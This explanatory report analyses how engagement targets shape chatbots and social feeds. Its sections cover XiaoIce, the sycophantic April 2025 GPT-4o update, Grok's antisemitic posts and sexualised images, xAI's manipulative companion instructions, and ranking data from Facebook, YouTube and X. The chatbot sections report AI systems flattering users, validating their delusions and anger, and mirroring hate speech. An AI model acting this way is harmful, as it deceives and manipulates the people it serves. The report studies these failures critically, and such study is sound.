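Microsoft made Tay after the success of XiaoIce, a chatbot it had launched in China in 2014. Lee wrote that the company wanted to see whether a similar chatbot would be "just as captivating" in a very different culture. According to Motherboard, he said XiaoIce had never received the kind of abuse that Tay did.

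XiaoIce, which Microsoft explicitly optimised for engagement, is evidence that engagement targets don't inevitably make chatbots hostile. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) measured success by the average number of conversation turns per session. They calculated it over one to six months because some tricks work only briefly. If a chatbot keeps replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?", the current conversation may last longer, but few people will want another one. Useful skills can shorten a session by finishing a task quickly, but they give people a reason to return.

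XiaoIce averaged 23 turns per session. Zhou and colleagues present excerpts from one man's conversations with it over about two months. He began by testing its features and ended up preferring it to anyone else when he needed to talk. After a woman rejected him, XiaoIce told him he was smart, cute and handsome. Microsoft had an engagement target for XiaoIce, and in these excerpts the chatbot was affectionate and complimentary.

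*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) reports that XiaoIce's longest session in China lasted 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours, and treats long sessions as evidence that users value XiaoIce. The long averaging period penalises replies that drive people away. But, as in the model of impulsive scrolling, long sessions don't show whether people find a companion helpful or just hard to leave.

Tay and XiaoIce differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of their objectives. Vanian attributes XiaoIce's good behaviour mainly to China's censored internet, which gave it less offensive text to learn from and would probably have stopped organised trolls. Microsoft also filtered certain topics, as Lui (2016) reported in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*. To design XiaoIce's personality around the users the company wanted, its researchers identified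 people whose conversations contained no swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests, found that most were young women, and gave XiaoIce the persona of a sympathetic 18-year-old girl.

XiaoIce eventually got into a different kind of trouble. In August 2017, the Chinese company Tencent removed it from a messaging app, where it was called XiaoBing. Darrow (2017) reports in *Uh Oh* that it had told users its "China dream is to go to America". That reply offended political authority without attacking anyone, so it was a failure only by the standards of Chinese censorship.

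### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot was praising them excessively. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

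OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company combines several reward signals in training, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

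An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can change the result. Suppose that the existing reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model of users' ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The total is a weighted average of the two rewards:

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

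Once users' ratings make up more than a third of the total weight, the flattering reply gets the higher total score, even though the existing reward still favours the honest one. OpenAI similarly said that its changes had weakened the influence of the "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Besides drawing on users' ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change might have contributed to the shift, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified it because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, is more definite. It reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

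GPT-4o is a clear case of training on ratings, although it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Controlled experiments can measure this better because they can change the training signal while keeping everything else the same.

### Why the tests favoured release

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users appeared to like the new version, though some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

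The A/B test probably had the same flaw as the training. OpenAI says its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies and usage patterns. If training teaches a model to win users' approval at the expense of their interests, a test that also measures approval will tend to favour that model. A larger test would have measured approval more precisely without removing this bias.

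Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate models to a handful and tested them with users. Four employees said one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and by then the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

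Thumbs-up ratings were part of the reward used to train GPT-4o, while return visits helped OpenAI choose between trained models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that OpenAI trained GPT-4o directly to maximise return visits, but choosing the version that brings people back can still favour flattery.

The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had warned about the problem. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *New York Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel specifically to discuss HH's sycophancy. One member said the team had found the model too eager to validate users and keep conversations going.

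Public reaction was much less favourable than the A/B test results. The loudest critics may not have been typical users, and a compliment that is pleasant once may become irritating after a few days. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which is consistent with the second possibility.

### The rollback and its limits

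OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. It then promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each release;
- allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release, even if A/B tests looked good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let some users volunteer to try new versions early;
- explain even small updates and their known limitations.

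The rollback did not remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG internally, but Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because it did not want to lose improvements in science, coding and mathematics. A reward that OpenAI first introduced in the April update can't have caused GG's flattery, though earlier versions may have used ratings in other ways, since OpenAI's first explanation said that it generally used such ratings in training.

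In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it still tracked daily, weekly and monthly return visits as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful. That month it also released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

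Commercial pressure remained. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told employees in October that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Better answers could achieve this as well as flattery could, but the target still gives the company a reason to prefer versions that people return to.

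### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. X users can ask it questions in public by mentioning its account in a post. On 8 July 2025, Grok began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* says Grok also suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hatred online. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

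Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed some of the code that prepared Grok's instructions. This accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. After testing different versions of the text, xAI blamed three of the instructions for Grok's behaviour. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third included the words "keep it engaging".

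The company said these instructions made Grok give unethical or controversial opinions to engage users. It said they also made Grok match the tone of earlier posts in a conversation, even when those posts contained hate speech. For example, if someone mentioned Grok beneath a series of antisemitic posts, an instruction to match their tone would have encouraged an antisemitic reply. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

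Grok's failure therefore came mainly from its prompt, though users' posts supplied some of the hostile content. There is no evidence that xAI had trained this behaviour on likes or replies. Grok had to interpret the instruction to be "engaging" without any measure of whether people were engaged. The explanation doesn't include separate results for each line of the prompt, so it is unclear how much harm came from asking Grok to be engaging and how much from telling it not to fear causing offence.

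Parts of the incident remain unclear. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. That instruction was not among the three that xAI blamed, though it gave similar guidance. Engadget reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without prompting, which is harder to explain as an echo of users' posts.

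xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts*. The mistake may have been in the instructions, but how a model responds to them depends on its training, and Czopek concludes that Grok's training probably contributed. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

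Grok and GPT-4o both failed by agreeing with users. Going along with a lonely person's grand ideas looks like flattery, but sycophancy can also produce hostile content when the user is hostile, such as hate speech for a neo-Nazi. OpenAI listed fuelling anger among GPT-4o's faults. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on whether users approved, while xAI itself wrote the instruction for Grok to match its users.

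### Did xAI loosen its limits to raise usage?

Later reporting raised the question of whether xAI had deliberately used provocative content to attract users. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told the reporters that Musk had championed a new metric, "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to Grok.

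xAI was relaxing its rules on sexual content during the same period. Three people said the company had originally told staff to skip such material when reviewing data, so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. Two people said this had changed by the summer of 2025. An employee who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nude images was acceptable, and another said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations.

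The most direct evidence of intent comes from the instructions for xAI's companion characters, which the *Washington Post* obtained and verified. xAI was using emotional and sexual content to hold people's attention. It told one character, Ani, to demand the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", act extremely jealous and be sexually explicit. It told other characters to leave users "wanting more" and to introduce a question or story if the conversation stalled.

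The consequences became much more public after xAI built its image-editing tools into X in December 2025. According to a press article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Many users then asked Grok to undress women in photographs. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

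Usage rose at the same time. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote on 6 January that the platform had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. Average daily downloads of the Grok app from 1 to 19 January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. These reports don't show how much of the rise was due to sexual images, because the publicity may also have attracted people who had no interest in making them.

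Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the *Washington Post*'s detailed requests for comment. Musk had earlier said that he was not aware of Grok generating any naked images of minors and that it would refuse illegal requests. He attributed possible exceptions to "adversarial hacking" of prompts. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X's safety account blamed users and threatened to suspend them.

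By 9 January, xAI had limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) found that the separate Grok app still offered it free. X later said it would block images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images were illegal. The *Washington Post* found that American users of the app could still make such images afterwards.

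There is strong evidence that xAI loosened its limits while Musk was pushing for more usage. The claim that it did so to increase usage rests mainly on former employees' accounts, supported by the companion instructions, and the company has not answered it in detail. If the claim is true, people in charge of the product chose provocative content to improve a metric. This would be another way for an engagement objective to affect a chatbot, without any training on users' ratings.

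### What incident reports can establish

Screenshots, deleted posts and company apologies leave little doubt that Tay posted abuse, GPT-4o flattered users and Grok praised Hitler. The causes are less certain, because the companies hold the code and test records and have an interest in how the failures are explained. Microsoft emphasised a coordinated attack and xAI an accidental code change, and neither company questioned its basic aims in its explanation. OpenAI's admission that it had misjudged user feedback is more credible because it was embarrassing, and accounts from OpenAI employees partly support it.

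These reports give little evidence of how common such failures are. People chose to share Tay's most offensive tweets, so those examples don't show what proportion of its 96,000 tweets were abusive. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But reporters don't find every case, and ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. Some of the conversations also began before the April update, so the update can't have caused all of the crises.

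After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure alone doesn't establish how many of them would have had the same symptoms without ChatGPT, or whether a different training objective would have helped.

Incident reports probably also overrepresent hostile content. People notice within hours when a chatbot praises Hitler in public, but when it privately agrees with a user's bad plan, only that user sees the reply and may be pleased with it. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o version HH within days because its flattery was absurd enough to attract ridicule, but the milder version GG remained the default model for months.

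## What platform companies' own records show

Company records can show what a system was optimising for and what staff knew about the results, which incident reports leave open. Facebook, YouTube and X have all published information about how they rank content. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress a large collection of the company's internal documents. These records are strong evidence of objectives, ranking weights and staff concerns, but weaker evidence of effects on people, because the companies mostly measured what users clicked and saw, and seldom whether it changed their attitudes.

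### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less than before. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company quickly drew up a response that December. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, Facebook's main feed, would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to poorer mental health. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

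The company also had a commercial motive. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of the leaked documents, found that staff wanted to reverse the fall in engagement because they feared people might eventually leave. The new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave points for each interaction:

| Interaction | Points |
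|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, other reshare, or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral. One BuzzFeed list, about things that white people are "guilty of saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If each share and comment earned the full 30 points, together they would equal 870,000 likes before multipliers. CBS News reports that users who commented to express displeasure did not realise that doing so would bring them more posts of the same kind.

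The change achieved some of its aims. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Facebook's new proxy seemed closer to what people valued than time spent, but it still rewarded arguments.

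Political parties adapted to Facebook's new ranking. One Polish party's social media team told the company's researchers that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. These accounts are useful evidence that ranking can affect what people produce, which a test that compares only what two groups of users see could miss. However, the parties had a reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity, and Peretti's company had lost traffic since the change. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but it followed clashes over Catalan independence that could have caused it under any ranking.

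Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They focused on "downstream MSI", the part of a post's score that rewarded it for the comments and shares it was likely to receive as people reshared it. In early tests, weakening this reward for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

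Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Her memo is strong evidence that Facebook put engagement ahead of a promising fix, though Hagey and Horwitz do not report how much the fix would have reduced engagement. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts.

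### The angry reaction

Facebook also changed its mind about emoji reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a *Washington Post* investigation, traced the weight of the angry reaction:

| Date | Value of an angry reaction, in likes |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

Facebook at first gave all emoji reactions the same weight, which was more than a like, reasoning that choosing one took more effort and signalled a stronger feeling. A staff member warned that favouring "controversial" posts could encourage spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the angry reaction's weight that year, but the company decided not to treat one emotion differently from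 another. One reason for caution, which an employee pointed out, was that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the *Washington Post* for emphasising anger even though every emoji reaction had the same extra weight. Reason (2021) made a similar objection, pointing out that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" only 429 million times. At five points each, "love" reactions would earn about 55 billion points and "angry" reactions about 2 billion, compared with 63 billion for ordinary likes.

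Angry reactions therefore can't have dominated the feed as a whole. But they could still greatly affect particular posts, since 1,000 of them counted as much as 5,000 likes, and they were much more common on the kinds of post Facebook was trying to limit. Comments, worth up to 30 points each, may have done more than angry reactions to reward provocation.

After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, but were just as active. This suggests that the company could have acted earlier with little loss of activity. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from this change, because as part of the same effort Facebook also raised "love" and "sad" to two points and stopped counting single-character comments, which had been worth 15 likes each.

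High scores also undermined Facebook's attempts to limit harmful posts. The average post scored a few hundred, but a small number of posts scored as much as a billion. Halving a score of a billion still leaves 500 million, so those posts stayed at the top of the feed even after the company demoted them.

### Engagement near the limit of what is allowed

In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, a public note from November 2018, Zuckerberg wrote that engagement rises as content gets closer to breaking Facebook's rules, and illustrated this with a chart. The company's research suggested that this happened wherever it drew the line, even when people said afterwards that they disliked the content. The pattern applied to news, sexually suggestive photos and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech.

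Stricter rules would not solve the problem, because people would engage most with whatever was just inside the new limit. Zuckerberg proposed training AI systems to recognise this "borderline" content and show it to fewer people, so that creators would have less reason to make it.

The penalty has to be large enough to offset the extra engagement. Suppose a borderline post gets three times as many reactions per viewer as an ordinary post. If Facebook halves the post's audience, it still gets 1.5 times as many reactions in total, so a creator who wants reactions still has a reason to make it. The incentive disappears only when the company cuts the audience to a third or less.

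Zuckerberg's note gives no figures for how steeply engagement rises, and it describes an average, so many borderline posts may attract little interest. He compares the pattern to cable news and a century of tabloids, which supports the view that demand is part of the cause, but he did not treat demand as a reason to leave the ranking alone. An internal presentation from the same year, quoted by The Verge, was blunter: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." According to the presentation, without checks, Facebook would show users increasingly divisive content to gain their attention.

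### YouTube's watch time and borderline videos

YouTube changed its proxy from clicks to watch time in 2012, earlier than Facebook changed its own, and gave up some views to get more watch time. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. Optimising for watch time penalises a misleading thumbnail if people leave once the video starts, but watch time, like session length, doesn't show whether people value what they watch. YouTube later added surveys that ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars.

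In January 2019, YouTube said it would recommend fewer videos that were borderline or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or claiming that the Earth is flat. People could still find the videos through searches and subscriptions. That December, YouTube reported that Americans were spending an average of 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

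If the figure is accurate, changing the ranking alone had a large effect. But YouTube decided which videos were borderline, and the figure does not cover viewing through subscriptions, searches or links from other sites. Some viewers may have found the videos another way, so outside studies of what people watch are a useful check.

### X's published weights

X has published more of its ranking formula than Facebook or YouTube. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights that Twitter released in 2023: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who thought the emphasis on replies was very similar to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric.

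X added working weights to its new public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by a marketing agency, lists them. The main ones are:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
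| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

A reply was now worth 10 likes, but the negative weights were much larger. A 0.1% chance that a viewer would report a post lowered its score by 0.234, which cancelled out a 4.7% chance of a reply.

A weight's size alone does not show how much it affects ranking. According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect how often people take each action as well as how much X values it. Few people copy links, so the weight for that action may have little effect on most posts. Writing about the 2023 code in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan pointed out that doubling a post's score does not double its reach, because reach also depends on how users respond and how the system reacts in turn.

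X's model makes about sixty predictions for each post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, but the published weights don't show which posts it predicts people will reply to. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that X said outside researchers had trained and run the scoring model before the release. That is evidence that the code works, but not that X's real feed avoids provocative posts.

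### The reply predictor and ragebait

In July 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the company was making posts more visible to "mutuals", people who follow each other. He said the ranking had been missing data on mutual follows, which had made replies feel like a "battleground" with strangers. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* noted that code released in May already contained such data, and that X had not explained the discrepancy.

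Bier gave a fuller explanation on 18 August, after he had left the job, in response to an outside study that had found X's feed promoting posts at odds with users' values. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the "largest contributor" to people seeing ragebait, or posts designed to make them angry. X knew that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. Bier said that the company had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July, and that this had reduced ragebait roughly tenfold.

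This is unusually direct support for the idea that rewarding replies can promote provocation, and it comes from someone who had overseen the product. The claimed improvement is less certain. The agency's list of weights shows a 15-point bonus for mutuals, which raises a reply from 5 points to 20, a fourfold increase rather than a 15-fold one. Bier may have been describing the size of the bonus.

To see how the change could help, suppose a stranger's provocative post has a 3% chance of a reply and a friend's post has a 1% chance (both numbers are invented). Before the change, replies would add 0.15 to the score of the stranger's post and 0.05 to the friend's. Afterwards, they would add 0.20 to the friend's, moving it ahead. But a friend's provocative post would get the same bonus, so the change reduces ragebait only if friends provoke each other less than strangers do. It would also make little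 difference to someone with few mutuals.

Nobody outside X appears to have tested the tenfold figure, and Bier did not explain how the company measured ragebait. *Twitter Thoughts For You* comes closest to an independent check, with a count of one person's feed. After the July change, accounts the person followed made up 37% of the first 300 items, up from 27% in an earlier count. Posts from other accounts therefore fell by only about 14%. Ragebait could have fallen much further in that feed only if X removed it far more often than other posts, or if much of it had come from accounts the person followed.

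X later worked on a more direct remedy. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of code from late 2026, describes labels for posts that push people to reply. X says the ranking does not count predicted replies to labelled posts, but Mick could not confirm that this was in use because one switch was missing from the public code.

### The companies' defence

Companies argue that users shape their own feeds. In *You and the Algorithm* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, pointed out that people choose their friends and the pages they follow. People also appear to prefer ranked feeds. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee wrote that usage dropped immediately whenever Facebook turned ranking off.

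That is good evidence that ranking makes people use Facebook more, but usage alone doesn't show whether they are better off. The same employee thought ranking had made friendships on the site less meaningful. Users' choices explain only part of what they see. According to internal data reported by CBS News, users were twice as likely to see content that others had reshared as content from pages they had chosen to follow.

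Another argument is that outrage is bad for business. Clegg wrote that advertisers do not want their brands beside extreme or hateful content, as many had made clear in a boycott the previous summer. Meta (2023), as Facebook's parent company is now called, told the Senate that it did not aim to give people the most provocative content and would not consider a team successful if the team's changes increased both engagement and problematic content.

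Facebook's experience with the angry reaction partly supports the argument that platforms have a long-term interest in avoiding outrage, since the company lost no measurable activity when it stopped rewarding anger. But that interest doesn't guarantee that managers will act on it when they judge a particular change by its effect on engagement, as Zuckerberg did with downstream MSI. Meta did not directly answer a senator's question about whether it gave teams targets for visits and active users.

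Meta told the Senate that hate speech made up about 0.02% of views in the third quarter of 2022. That figure counts only views of posts that break Meta's rules. It leaves out the posts that Zuckerberg had described as most engaging, which came close to breaking the rules without doing so.

The companies also object that leaked documents give a partial picture. Haugen chose what to copy, and journalists chose what to report. Cameron and colleagues published 37 files on ranking but withheld two parts of a series on MSI because they contained sensitive information. They also note that other employees disputed some claims in the 2018 presentation, so an employee's opinion is weak evidence of what the company as a whole believed. A record of a ranking weight or a launch decision is harder to dismiss, and Meta could publish the missing context.

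Facebook spokesman Andy Stone argued in 2021 that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, so a change in how it ranked posts could not be their source. That is a fair reply to people who blame Facebook for polarization as a whole, but ranking can still make existing divisions worse.

In November 2025, Reuters reported on court filings that described an internal 2020 Meta study of Facebook's effects on users. People who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project, and Stone said its method was flawed. The study compared using Facebook with not using it, so it can't separate the effect of provocative posts from that of everything else on the site.

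## Studies of what deployed feeds amplify

Researchers outside a platform rarely see its launch decisions, but they can examine the feed that results. Some compare the posts that a ranking chose for someone with those the same person would have seen under a simpler rule, such as newest first. Others record volunteers' browsing and check whether the volunteers reached each video or post through a recommendation, a subscription, a search or a link on another site.

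These designs can give opposite impressions of the same platform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recommendations raise the share of extreme videos offered to users from 1% to 2%, but almost all the clicks on the extra videos come from people who already subscribe to extreme channels. A comparison with the baseline would show that the share had doubled, while browsing records would show that nearly all the viewers were subscribers.

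### Paired feeds from Twitter users

The most detailed comparison with a baseline is Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter. For the study, 806 American users installed a browser extension in February 2023. It hid the page while copying the top of their ranked feed, so that they could not read it first. At the same time, the researchers collected the newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, using Twitter's servers. They kept the first ten tweets from each feed, excluding advertisements.

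Participants then rated all the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. They judged the emotions of each tweet's author and, for political tweets, partisanship and out-group hostility. They also reported how each tweet made them feel, including about people on the left and the right, and lastly whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Many people took part more than once, so Milli and colleagues collected 1,730 pairs of feeds.

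Comparing each user's two feeds controls for whom they follow. Someone who follows a lot of angry accounts will see angry tweets in both feeds, so only the difference between the two reflects the ranking. But that difference could also reflect the user's preference for the angrier tweets from those accounts, since Twitter offers no way to follow only those. The question about wanting to see similar tweets helps to separate this preference from a ranking that exploits quick reactions.

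An early version of the paper called the study a randomized experiment. The final version, published in 2025, calls it a "preregistered algorithmic audit". "Preregistered" means that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. "Audit" is the better word because the researchers randomized the order of the tweets but didn't assign people to use one feed or the other. The study therefore measures which tweets the ranking selected and people's immediate reactions to them.

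### More anger and slightly less wanted politics

Milli and colleagues report most differences in standard deviations, which reflect how much participants' chronological feeds differed from one another. A positive number means the ranked feed scored higher.

| Measure | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | 0.75 |
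| Anger felt by readers | 0.27 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 |
| Out-group hostility | 0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of their political out-group | −0.17 |
| Readers' opinion of their own side | 0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | 0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

In the raw averages from Milli and colleagues' supplement, about 8.5% of tweets in the chronological feeds attacked the opposing political side, compared with 11.6% in the ranked feeds. That is an increase of more than a third, but it amounts to one extra hostile tweet in every 32. A similar audit by Paul Bouchaud and colleagues found that people saw an average of 30 tweets per session. If the rest of the feed resembled the top, the ranking added about one hostile tweet per session.

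The ranked and chronological feeds contained about the same number of political tweets. However, 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feeds expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds.

The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry with the ranked feed, because platforms keep the rankings that bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more of the other three emotions, including anger.

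People also liked the ranked feed slightly more overall, even though they were less keen on its political tweets. Asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, they answered about 0.47 for the ranked feed and 0.52 for the chronological feed, on a scale from −1 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). They still wanted most of the political tweets in the ranked feed, so these results don't support the claim that Twitter was filling feeds with politics that users hated. They do show that people didn't value the ranked political tweets more than the newest ones, even though Twitter's own A/B tests had found that ranking increased time spent on the site.

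The choice of baseline may explain some of the difference in anger. The most frequent accounts in the chronological feeds included Reuters, the *New York Times* and two accounts that post shopping bargains. These accounts fill a chronological feed because they post constantly, and their news headlines and video game discounts contain little anger. Limiting the comparison to political tweets excludes the bargains but still includes the headlines.

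Participants' politics could also have affected how they judged a tweet's tone, so the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets too. The results were broadly similar. The sample skewed young and Democratic, with 53% of participants under 35 and 56% identifying as Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

A snapshot also misses slower effects. If authors had already learned to write angrier tweets because the ranking rewarded them, or if Twitter's recommendations had led people to follow angrier accounts, angrier tweets would appear in both feeds and the comparison would understate the ranking's influence. However, a reader's worse opinion of the other side may not last beyond the survey. Detecting lasting changes requires a field experiment, such as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026),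 which assigned X users to one of the two feeds for seven weeks.

The data also predate X's present ranking system. They are good evidence that a widely used engagement ranking amplified hostile posts in early 2023, but they don't show whether the current formula, with its heavy penalties for muting and reporting, does the same.

### Re-ranking the tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed for each participant. They scored each tweet the participant had rated as 1 if the person wanted to see it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to see it. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. This analysis was exploratory, meaning it was not part of the original plan.

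The new feed was less partisan and less hostile than the ranked feed, and contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. Almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents.

Ranking by stated preference could therefore reinforce an echo chamber, in which people mostly hear from their own side. The engagement ranking, by contrast, raised the share of political tweets that came from the reader's out-group from 11% to 16%, and readers saw more hostility along with them. Readers' opinions of both sides were about the same under either ranking, so there is no sign that ranking by stated preference would reduce affective polarization.

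When several tweets had the same number of points, the researchers tried choosing the less hostile ones instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostility without adding more content from the reader's own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible answers. For example, if someone wants to see 12 tweets and the feed has room for ten, dropping the two most hostile fits that person's answers as well as dropping any other two.

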